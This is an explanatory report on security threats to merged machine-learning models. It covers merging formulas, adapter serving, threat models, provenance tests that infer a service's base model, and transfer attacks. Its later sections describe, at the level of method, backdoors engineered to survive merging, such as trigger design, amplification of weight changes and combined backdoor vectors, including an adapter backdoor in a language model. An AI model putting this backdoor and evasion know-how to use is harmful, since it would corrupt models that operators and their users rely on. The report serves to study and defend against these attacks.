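# Security threats to merged machine-learning models in shared deployment settings

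## What a merged model is and how it is served

A merged model is a single neural network whose weights come from arithmetic on the weights of several other networks, usually with no further training. People merge models because one network that can classify satellite images, road signs and house numbers takes about as much computing power to run as a network that does only one of those jobs, and because merging requires none of the original training data. Merging also creates security problems, since the person who serves the merged model through an API (a programming interface that accepts inputs and returns answers) may know little about where the original networks came from, and an attacker may have copies of some of them.

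### Base models and task vectors

Few organisations train a large network from scratch. Most start from a *base model*, which a developer has already trained on a broad collection of text or images, and *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset until the model does one job well. In the simplest case, fine-tuning keeps the architecture the same and slightly changes the value of each weight, which is a number.

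Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives a *task vector*. If $\theta_0$ stands for the full list of weights in the base model and $\theta_t$ for the list in the model fine-tuned on task $t$, the task vector is

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

Most merging methods work on these differences. The fine-tuned models that supply them are the *components* of the merge.

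Merging and ensembling both pool several models. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ensemble keeps every model and combines their predictions, whereas a merge combines the weights beforehand and leaves one model. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its definition, which requires the finished model to run without the complete source models. An operator therefore cannot simply switch off a component that turns out to be bad. The remedy is to recompute the merge without it, which requires a record of what went in.

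### Why the components need a common base

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network, even if both originals were accurate. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute much of this to the order of units within layers. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^L$ equivalent arrangements of its units, so a single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million. Two separately trained networks will almost certainly have similar features at different positions, so averaging them blends unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same role in every model and mostly keeps it.

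The rest of the explanation concerns the *loss*, the number that training reduces (roughly, how wrong the model is). Picture every possible setting of the weights as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way, so models with a common base tend to end up in the same valley. Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them, never rising more than a small tolerance above the worse of the two ends. Their average is the midpoint of that line, and Song and Zheng give a bound on how bad the midpoint can be:

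$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\beta$ caps how quickly its slope can change. Halving the distance between the components cuts the worst case to a quarter. The bound explains why a shared base helps, but $\beta$ is very hard to estimate for a large model, so an operator can't use the bound to predict whether a particular merge will work. Cai and colleagues likewise note that some combinations of tasks collapse and that current theory cannot predict which.

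*MergeSE* (2026) describes a tool for merging software-engineering models, with an inspection step that checks whether components are compatible by comparing the direction in which fine-tuning moved each weight. Components from the same base agreed in direction to a useful degree, while agreement between components from different bases was close to chance. *MergeBench* (2025) points out that two models descended from the same pretrained model may still be incompatible because they split text into units differently or use variants of the architecture. There are methods for aligning networks with different starting points, and a large part of Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), covers them, but the open-source community mostly merges fine-tuned versions of one base.

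### The formulas

*Weight averaging* takes the plain mean of $T$ components:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t$$

*Task arithmetic* adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a merging coefficient $\lambda$, and adds the result to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t$$

A single weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in one component and 0.40 in another. Averaging the components gives (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. In task arithmetic, the two task vectors contain +0.20 and −0.10 at this position, which sum to +0.10. A coefficient of 0.3 scales this to 0.03, so the merged weight is 0.53. A computer can quickly repeat this calculation for a billion weights. In a sample log in *MergeSE*, merging two small code-analysis models took 4.9 seconds, and the tool needs no graphics processor.

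Averaging is task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/T$. In the example, 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 again gives 0.55. With seven components, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.14. Each component contributes less as the merge grows, so the result can end up closer to the base model, which probably explains some of averaging's weak performance.

The example also contains a conflict. One component pushes the weight up, the other pulls it down, and the changes partly cancel. *TIES-Merging* tries to limit this kind of interference. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each weight it then elects a sign, positive or negative, according to which direction has more total change behind it. Finally it combines only the changes that agree with the elected sign. Gangwal and Sharma (2025), in *Merge Now, Regret Later*, write $\Psi$ for the whole procedure:

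$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Psi(\tau_t)$$

If both changes in the example survive trimming, the merge keeps the positive sign and drops the −0.10. A coefficient of 0.3 then gives 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.56. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) divide the surviving sum by the number of components, which would give 0.53. Because the same nominal method and coefficient can produce different weights, a documented coefficient means little without the formula.

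*AdaMerging* learns its coefficients. In the task-wise version each component gets its own:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\,\tau_t$$

In the layer-wise version each component gets a separate coefficient for every layer $l$ of the network:

$$\theta^{\,l}_{\text{merged}} = \theta^{\,l}_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{l}_t\,\tau^{\,l}_t$$

AdaMerging searches for coefficients that minimise the entropy of the merged model's outputs on unlabelled inputs, which come without correct answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so low entropy means confident predictions. If the coefficients were 0.4 for the first component and 0.1 for the second, the example weight would become 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.57. The method relies on confident predictions being more likely to be correct, which is often but not always true.

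*Representation surgery* repairs a model after merging. Shortly before a network gives its answer, it has turned the input into a list of numbers, the *representation*, from which it reads the answer off. A merged model's representations differ from those of its components in a consistent way for each task, and researchers call this difference representation bias. Surgery trains a small correction module $\Phi_t$ for each task, which estimates the bias so that the system can subtract it:

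$$\hat{Z}_t = Z_t - \Phi_t(Z_t)$$

$Z_t$ is the merged model's representation of inputs from task $t$, and training brings the corrected version $\hat{Z}_t$ as close as possible to the representation the original component would have produced. Whoever performs the repair therefore needs access to the original components. Because each task has its own module, the serving system must also know which task a request belongs to, which plain merging does not require.

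Gangwal and Sharma measured what these methods deliver on seven image-classification tasks, using CLIP, a widely used image model, as the base.

| Model | Average accuracy | With representation surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without fine-tuning | 46.1% | – |
| Weight averaging | 66.2% | 81.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.1% | 82.9% |
| TIES-Merging | 74.3% | 84.2% |
| AdaMerging | 79.1% | 85.7% |
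| Seven separate fine-tuned models | 92.7% | – |

Some odd results don't show up in the averages. On a dataset of car models, task arithmetic scored 58.1%, slightly below the base model's 59.7% without fine-tuning.

This ranking does not carry over to language models. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, collected twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random subsets of them with six methods (AdaMerging was not among them). Across sixteen benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than one percent, and TIES-Merging stayed close to the base model's performance. The fine-tuned models had overlapping or even conflicting training goals, which makes this a harder test than seven cleanly separated image tasks and probably closer to what an operator finds when choosing models from a public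 site. The methods also differ in how easily attacks carry over to the merged model, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them.

### Adapters, folded in or kept apart

Fine-tuning need not change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. If the original matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

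$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The pairs of small matrices make up an *adapter*. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a pair of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Sixteen is the median rank in a census of 7,051 public adapters in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026). An adapter of rank 64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 0.21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for the model itself, according to *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). The saving is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into many specialised sub-networks and need adapter weights for each. For one Qwen3 model of this type, the adapter takes 6.18 gigabytes and the model takes 60.

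An operator can permanently merge an adapter into the model by replacing $W$ with $W + BA$. The adapter then adds no computation, but everyone who uses that copy of the model gets the adapter's behaviour. Alternatively, the operator can leave $W$ unchanged and compute $BAx$ separately, choosing an adapter for each request. This adds computation proportional to $r(d+k)$ for every adapted matrix and every token (a word or piece of a word). In the example above, that is 131,072 multiplications on top of 16.8 million. Requests that need different adapters can then share one copy of the base model and even one batch.

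Folding several adapters into the same base is model merging, because $BA$ is the task vector for that matrix and the formulas above apply to it. The sum must use the products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, because averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately creates cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which belong to neither component. Engineers who build serving systems also call a single folded-in adapter "merged". Merging matters for security because every request to a merged model uses all of its components, whereas separate adapters can also serve as a form of access control.

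### Private, public and shared serving

A merged model behind a *private API* takes requests only from the operator's own staff and software, so an attacker needs an account or some other foothold before sending requests directly. The inputs may still come from outside. For example, a model that sorts incoming mail on a closed network processes text that strangers wrote.

A *public API* accepts requests from anyone who signs up. Gangwal and Sharma base their threat model on an image-moderation service with a public API. Its owner downloads separate classifiers for pictures of guns, drugs and gore, merges them, and lets the public submit images. The attacker uploaded the gun classifier and has only *black-box access* to the finished service, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights. However, they also have the gun classifier, which is closely related to the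 merged model.

On a *shared platform*, several customers, or *tenants*, use the same serving system. Chen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for language models, in which tenants share one base model, the system activates a different adapter for each tenant or application, and a single batch can mix requests from many of them. A platform could also give all its tenants one merged model, and each tenant would then depend on every component. Some providers sell merging itself. *RogueMerge* (2026) describes "Merging-as-a-Service", which lets practitioners assemble a model from specialised ones, and warns that these open merges typically draw on unverified public uploads.

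Outsiders know little about how shared platforms work under real traffic. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 published systems for serving many variants of one model and found no public log of language-model requests that includes the adapter used for each request. Their main experiments typically used 20 adapters.

### How common merging is

Nobody has an exact count of merged models. The best available figure is from Gangwal and Sharma, who put the number at over 30,000 in September 2025. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models of all kinds as of June 2026, according to Cai and colleagues, who cite the site's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). Merged models would therefore make up between one and two percent of the site. This fits with *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, in which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million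 models on the site and found merges "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derivative.

The true number is probably higher, because Laufer and colleagues could count only the family relationships that uploaders had logged. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. Public counts also exclude merges that companies build and keep in-house.

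Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached top positions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open language models. There are also many models available to merge. A public dataset, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which 94,320 are adapters.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. For images, "slightly" often means that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount, small enough that a person still sees the same picture.

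A *surrogate* is a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target to prepare an attack. For a merged model, the obvious candidates are the public base model and any component the attacker has uploaded or can download.

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends it to a target model whose weights they cannot see. This works when the two models make similar mistakes, and a single request may be enough.

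In a *query attack*, the attacker sends an input, reads the target's answer, adjusts the input and tries again. This can work without a surrogate, but it usually takes many requests, which the operator can try to detect or restrict.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the model performs normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss it.

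A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a language model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attack consists only of text, so the attacker does not have to change the model's weights.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The definition of that goal varies so much between studies that their rates are not comparable.

Gangwal and Sharma count an attack as successful whenever the model's top prediction for the altered image differs from its top prediction for the original, whether or not the original prediction was right. If a merged model misclassifies a road sign and the attack changes its prediction to the correct one, the attack still counts as a success. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports "harmful response rates" of up to 85.4% for merged language models, so a success there is an answer with harmful content. That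 figure is the highest result across a range of models and merging methods. Comparing it with a rate of changed image labels would not show which threat is worse.

Gangwal and Sharma report a relative transfer success rate, which is the rate at which adversarial examples change the merged models' predictions divided by the rate at which they change the base model's. On a dataset of textures, examples prepared on the base model changed its predictions 32.7% of the time and those of the eight merged models 63.4% of the time on average, a relative rate of 194%. Their headline result of over 95% is also a relative rate, so it does not by itself mean that 95 of every 100 altered images changed the merged models' predictions.

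## Deciding who might attack and what they can find out

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what each attacker can reach, what they know, what they want and what resources an attack would take. For a merged model, it has to cover the period before the service launches, because the people who supply and combine the components handle its weights before any customer sends a request.

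### Writing the threat model

Gangwal and Sharma describe their attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An operator also needs an estimate of cost, and a way of catching people who belong on the list twice. A workable order is:

1. List everyone who touches the model, by name where possible: account holders, the uploader of each component, whoever runs the merge, and other customers on the same system.
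2. Write down what each of them can do before the merge and after it. These often differ sharply. An uploader chooses every weight in a component beforehand and may have no access at all afterwards.
3. Write down what each of them knows. Keep what the operator has told them apart from what they could work out by querying the service.
4. State each goal as something a tester could measure. "Evade moderation" is too vague, whereas "get the label 'acceptable' for a picture of a gun" is testable.
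5. Estimate the cost in accounts, queries, computing time and risk of getting caught.
6. Go through the list again, ask which positions one person could hold at once, and add up the access.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Likely goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside API user | Sends inputs and reads answers | Public base models and components, plus whatever the answers let them infer | A wrong label, an answer the model should refuse, or private training data | An account and some queries |
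| Component supplier | Sets every weight of one component before the merge, with no special access afterwards | That component, its training data and its base model, but usually not the other components | Hidden behaviour that survives the merge, or a surrogate for later attacks | One fine-tuning run and an upload, with no guarantee that anyone will use it |
| Whoever performs the merge | All components, the merging coefficients and the finished weights | The whole recipe, though rarely the components' training data | Passing off a changed model as the agreed one, or copying somebody's component | Little effort, but suspicion falls on them first |
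| Another tenant | An account on the same serving system, and sometimes an adapter of their own | What the platform tells its customers, often including the base model | Another tenant's data or adapter, or a slower service for a rival | A subscription |

Gangwal and Sharma's threat model covers the first two rows. The other two follow from the access a job or subscription provides, so an operator should adjust them to its own contracts. A tenant can usually do everything an outside user can, and may also learn something from sharing the machine, for example from response times.

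The third row describes an insider if the operator's own engineer runs the merge, or a contractor if the operator buys merging as a service. The contractor could alter the model and still deliver a file that performs well. An operator who has the components and the full recipe can check for this by repeating the merge and comparing the result with the delivered file, whereas repeating ordinary training would take a great deal of computation. The two files should match apart from rounding, provided that any random step uses the same seed.

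### The image-moderation service, step by step

In Gangwal and Sharma's moderation example, the attacker is first a supplier, fine-tuning a public base model to recognise guns and uploading the result. The attacker still has a copy of this gun classifier after the owner merges it and opens the service. Because they can see all its weights, they can work out offline which small changes to a picture of a gun would make the classifier miss it. They then submit the altered picture as an ordinary customer.

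The uploaded classifier can be accurate and free of hidden behaviour, so it would pass an inspection that would catch a backdoored component. The danger arises because the served model resembles a model whose weights the attacker holds.

Formally, the attacker looks for an altered picture $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$\arg\max_j f(\tilde{x})_j \neq \arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

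Here $f$ is the merged model, $x$ the original picture and $\epsilon$ the most that any pixel value may move.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, which is easier than what a real evader needs to do. The service still blocks a picture if its label changes from "gun" to "drugs". When Gangwal and Sharma targeted one particular wrong label, adversarial examples prepared on the base model almost never transferred to the merged model (a relative rate of 0.14%), while those prepared on a component transferred at a relative rate of 80.55%. An attacker who needs the label "acceptable" may therefore gain much more from access to a component than from knowing the base model.

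The assumed attacker knows the architecture and that the owner merged models, and has the weights of either the base model or one component. The attacker also has some unlabelled images of the relevant kind, but no training data. This last restriction is stricter than the scenario implies, since someone who fine-tuned a gun classifier must have had images to train it on.

The weakest assumption is that the owner chose the attacker's model, since an uploader can't make anyone pick theirs from the millions available. However, the attack doesn't require an upload. If the owner used a stranger's public gun classifier, the attacker can download the same file and use it as the same surrogate. Uploading a model also lets the attacker plant a backdoor, and it guarantees that they have a copy even if the public one later disappears.

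This example is hypothetical. Gangwal and Sharma did not attack a live service, and their datasets contain images of subjects such as road signs and satellite views. They also attacked each task with the component model for that task, using the road-sign model against road-sign predictions, for example. Their results therefore don't show whether a gun classifier would help someone get a picture of drugs past the service.

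An operator who assessed the supplier and the customer separately could easily miss this attack, because a supplier alone cannot query the finished service and a customer alone cannot see any weights. Someone who is both can study a closely related model in full detail and then send the resulting inputs to the deployed model. Closing the supplier's account does little, because they can open another. A tenant could also hold both roles by uploading an adapter that the platform merges into a shared model, as could an employee of a merging company who has an account with its client.

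### Can an outsider work out the base model?

An outsider may be able to identify a service's base model even if the service doesn't name it. A guess has a fair chance of being right, because people fine-tune some families of models far more than others. For language models, the outsider can also check the guess with *provenance tests*. Researchers developed these largely to catch companies that reuse somebody else's model in breach of its licence, but many of the tests need only a customer's access to the service being tested.

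#### Comparing next-token answers

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same token as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) base a statistical test on this similarity in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The tester sends unfinished sentences to both the suspect service and a candidate parent and compares the first token of each answer. The sentences must have several plausible continuations; "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model would continue it with "be".

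If $f$ is the candidate parent, $g$ the suspect, and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the prompts, their similarity is the share of prompts on which they agree:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the two tokens match and 0 when they don't.

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree. In one benchmark, pairs of pretrained models matched on 33% of prompts on average, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 matched on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several *control models*, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. The candidate passes only if it agrees with the suspect more often than every control does, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

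Suppose a service agrees with the candidate on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of nine controls on 450. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. If the closest control had agreed on 500 prompts, the gap would have been smaller than one standard error, and the tester could not have concluded anything.

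Nine comparisons also give nine chances of a false alarm. To account for this, the Holm–Bonferroni correction sorts the nine probabilities from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no higher than 0.05/9, the next no higher than 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. This limits the chance of any false alarm from sampling noise to 5%, but the correction can't make up for a bad choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random, precision (the share of named parents that were correct) was 55% on one benchmark and under 10% on the other.

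With full sets of controls and 3,000 prompts per model, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall (the share of true parents it found) of 80% to 90%. Choosing more informative prompts reduced the number needed to about 500, with similar accuracy. Precision came close to 100% when the tester already suspected a particular parent. This is probably the usual situation for an attacker with a short list of popular base models.

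These figures are for models of up to four billion parameters, and later retests were less favourable. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 116 pairs of models, with 600 prompts each. Precision was 94.3%, so a match was still good evidence, but recall was only 52.1%, so not finding one meant little.

Chat formatting causes a bigger problem. A pretrained base model continues the text it receives, but a chat service wraps the user's message in hidden formatting and begins a reply. The first tokens may differ even if the underlying models are closely related. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured this effect using AUC, the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Next-token testing scored 0.556 when they queried each model through its usual interface and 0.988 when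 they sent raw text to every model.

#### Comparing decisions

This should give an operator little reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues also built a test that works with chat formatting, using multiple-choice questions. A model's answers divide the questions into *decision regions*, one for each option, and a fine-tuned model tends to keep its parent's regions.

The tester begins with 3,000 exam questions and the candidate base model, whose internal scores anyone can read if its weights are public. The tester looks for questions that the base model gets wrong in the same way under most orderings of the options, preferably with confidence, and that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in that way. A teacher suspects copying when two students share a string of odd mistakes, whereas shared right answers may only mean that both studied. The tester then puts the best 40 questions to the suspect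 model in four orderings each, which takes 160 requests.

In one comparison, a chat version of Qwen 2.5 shared 39 of its base model's 40 selected answers, while a separately pretrained Qwen 3 model shared 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated pairs. In another experiment, which varied system prompts, role-play instructions, document retrieval and sampling settings, it detected 93.5% at the same false-alarm rate. A custom system prompt therefore does little to hide which base model is in use.

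#### Several ancestors, and ordinary traffic

Both of these tests look for a link to one source at a time, but a merged model has several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that returns a set of ancestors. It measures how far each candidate's answers lie from the suspect's, then shuffles the distances among the candidates many times to see how often chance alone would make the closest candidate stand out as much. If this rarely happens, the method adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average. The method takes many more queries than the other two tests. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, and performance levelled off somewhere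 between 15,000 and 70,000.

READER, a method that Liu and colleagues propose, estimates which of 100 known models is behind a service from its answers to ordinary questions, so watching for strange prompts would not reveal the attack. It runs the answers through a separate language model and feeds that model's internal states to a classifier. The method identified the right model 50.4% of the time from a single answer and 96.2% of the time from 100 answers. When Liu and colleagues cut each answer to 32 tokens, accuracy from 100 answers fell to 15.9%.

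#### How far this reaches for merged models

Only one of the four studies reports merged models as a category in its experiments.

| Study | Merged models in the experiments | What the test can identify | What it leaves unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | No such category; the benchmarks consist of pretrained models and fine-tuned derivatives | The most likely single parent | Any further parents |
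| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, 7 of 56 models | Whether two models share a lineage | The components, the merging method and the coefficients |
| Qiu and colleagues | No, only models fine-tuned one after another | A set of likely ancestors | How several parents contributed to one merge |
| Liu and colleagues | No separate result for merges | The most likely source on a fixed list | Any source missing from the list, such as a private merge |

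Zhang and colleagues detected 87.8% of related pairs overall, but this is weaker evidence about merged models than it appears. Each of the seven merges is the suspect in two related pairs, so merges account for only 14 of the 98. The overall rate implies about 12 misses, and most of those could have involved merges. There is no particular reason to expect that, since the components of a merge normally share a base and their average should still resemble it. Still, the pooled figure does not establish the detection rate for merged models.

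Identifying the components is harder, because every model fine-tuned from the same base will resemble the merge to some extent, including models that never went into it. Qiu and colleagues mention merging as a reason for wanting sets of ancestors, but in their experiments the suspect descended from a parent, which descended from a grandparent. Averaging seven siblings is a different case, so the 96% can't be assumed to apply to it.

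All four studies concern language models, so they don't directly show what an outsider could learn about the image-moderation service. An image classifier may well be easier to test, since it sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of decision regions from earlier work on classifiers, which used inputs near the boundary between two labels.

An operator could try to disguise the model by deliberately altering its answers. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. don't test such alterations, so there is no tested amount to recommend. An attacker can also tolerate more errors in identifying the base model than a court can, because an attacker with three plausible candidates can prepare an attack on each and see which one works.

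### What to treat as secret

The threat model should assume that a determined customer knows the base model and therefore its architecture. Even when Gangwal and Sharma used surrogates with a different architecture from the target, merging gave no reliable protection against the examples they prepared. The operator should also assume that the attacker has every public component and knows that the model is a merge. Staff, contractors and suppliers may all know this and could tell a customer, and some suppliers may be customers themselves.

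None of the provenance studies recovers the list of components, the merging method or the coefficients. An operator can reasonably treat these as confidential, but shouldn't rely on their secrecy for protection. The attacker in the moderation example doesn't need them, because the gun classifier works as a surrogate whether the owner multiplied its task vector by 0.3 or 0.4. Query attacks don't need them either.

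The merging recipe matters more if every component is public, because an outsider then needs only the recipe to make an exact copy of the merged model. With that copy, the attacker could prepare adversarial examples on the target's own weights, without relying on transfer from another model.

A simple recipe may also be easy to guess. Choosing three components from twenty plausible ones gives 1,140 combinations, and ten possible values for a single coefficient bring the total to 11,400 candidate merges. One small merge took 4.9 seconds in the *MergeSE* log, and at that rate computing them all would take less than sixteen hours. The attacker would still have to compare each candidate with the service, which could take much longer and which the studies above do not attempt. A limit on queries would not stop such a search, because the attacker could reuse one saved set of the service's answers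 for every comparison. Layer-wise coefficients would make the search much larger.

If the operator trained one component in-house and never released it, nobody can rebuild the merge exactly from public files, even if they know the full recipe. The weights of that component and of the merged model are the secrets most worth guarding. The operator's record of the recipe should be protected by the same access controls.

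## Checking other people's models before merging them

Whoever trains a component can hide a backdoor in it before the operator receives the file. Merging often disables backdoors by accident, but attackers have found ways to make them survive. The checks and repairs available to operators stop only some of these backdoors.

### Why merging weakens an ordinary backdoor

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model usually tests it on that model alone. A merge multiplies the attacker's task vector by a coefficient and adds other people's task vectors to it:

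$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_a\tau_a + \sum_{i\neq a}\lambda_i\tau_i$$

Here $\tau_a$ is the attacker's task vector and $\lambda_a$ is its coefficient. Setting $\lambda_a = 1$ with no other components gives the attacker's own model. Task arithmetic commonly uses a coefficient of 0.3, and averaging ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1.

A small reduction in the backdoor's strength can cause a large drop in its success rate. Suppose the correct class would normally lead the attacker's chosen class by 6 points, but the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's class, putting it ahead by 4. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, a coefficient of 0.3 reduces the trigger's contribution to 3 points, and the correct class leads by 3 even though part of the backdoor remains.

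Real networks aren't this tidy, but Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, observed much the same thing in image classifiers built on CLIP. In the attacker's own model, the representations of pictures containing the trigger clustered in the region of the attacker's chosen class. As the coefficient fell, they moved back towards where they would have been without the trigger. A classic backdoor with a fixed patch as its trigger worked on 100% of pictures before merging. After a merge with five clean components, it worked on 5.0% with task arithmetic and 2.0% with TIES-Merging. None of the four older attacks they tried worked on more than 29% of pictures after any merge.

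Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed using this effect as a defence. They put a different kind of backdoor into each of five copies of BERT, a small language model, and tested them on film reviews, among other texts. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model cut the attacks' success rates from 82–100% to 35–66%. Averaging all five with the clean model worked better, cutting the average success rate from 95.0% to 23.1%, because each backdoored model had a weight of only one sixth and no other model shared its trigger.

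Even that 23.1% overstates what was left of the backdoors, because a clean model mistakenly gave the attacker's preferred label to 18.4% of the same texts. Merging did not reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews. Across the experiments, it reduced attack success by about 75% on average, and people who already planned to merge got this protection without doing anything extra.

The result was sound for the attacks they tested, but those attacks were not designed to survive a merge. Even in 2024, merging did not always dilute backdoors reliably. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, two of which contained an existing type of backdoor. The merging method with the best accuracy still left attack success above 70% on the two affected tasks. The trigger also became more effective on a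 task whose own classifier was clean.

### Backdoors built to survive

#### Making the trigger work at any coefficient

BadMerging assumes an attacker who supplies one component and doesn't know the merging method, the coefficients or the other tasks. The attacker looks for a trigger that already tends to cause errors in the base model, so that the trigger has some effect even if the component's coefficient is close to zero. The attacker also trains the component to respond to the same trigger, so that the attack works when the coefficient is close to one. This training also covers blends of the two cases.

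When one of six merged components was malicious, the attack succeeded between 96.7% and 99.98% of the time across five merging methods. Under task arithmetic, the success rate was 18.2% with the trigger alone and 21.8% with the specially trained component and an ordinary trigger, so the attack needs both. The merged model's average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so the operator could not have detected the attack from average accuracy.

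The attack can also affect tasks handled by other contributors' models. In one experiment, the malicious component classified everyday objects and animals, while a clean component classified road signs. The merged model classified road signs carrying the trigger as stop signs 92.9% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the merging method. The attacker needed only a few pictures of stop signs. An operator therefore can't confine the risk by accepting unknown components only for unimportant tasks.

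Removing a malicious component may not stop the attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger on a task-arithmetic merge without the attacker's component, the trigger still worked 96.4% of the time on the attacker's task, because it exploited a weakness in the base model. An operator who removes a malicious component should also add a clean one for the same task, or stop offering that task.

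#### Making the backdoor stronger

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, attacked language models with a method that isolates the weight changes responsible for a backdoor, discards many of the less important ones and amplifies the rest, so that the backdoor still works after merging scales them down. They used four merging methods to combine three versions of Llama-3-8B, each for a different text-classification task. The backdoor worked between 91.8% and 100% of the time, including on the two tasks the attacker had not prepared for. It also survived merges with models that other developers had published.

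At the highest level of amplification tested, the merged model's accuracy on one task fell to 69.8%, compared with 84.6% for a clean merge. An attacker who wants people to keep using the merged model therefore has to limit the amplification, and a very large task vector may also reveal the attack.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, took on a harder case for the attacker, in which one backdoored image classifier joins nine clean ones trained for the same task. Each has a weight of 0.1, and all nine clean models push towards the correct answer. They define a *backdoor vector* as the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

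$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Treating backdoors as vectors lets researchers add, subtract and compare them in the same way as task vectors. Researchers computed several backdoor vectors, combined them and kept only the changes that had the same direction in every vector, much as TIES-Merging resolves conflicts between components. This raised BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 97% on CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, and from 84% to 99.99% on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs. Accuracy on normal pictures barely changed. Giving a model a small weight in a large merge therefore does not guarantee safety.

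#### Hiding a backdoor in a useful adapter

Adapters are an attractive target because they are small and people download them freely. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) backdoored a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B so that they answered questions about one company by naming another. The backdoor worked 85% of the time in the coding adapter and 92.5% in the mathematics adapter, and both remained useful for their intended tasks.

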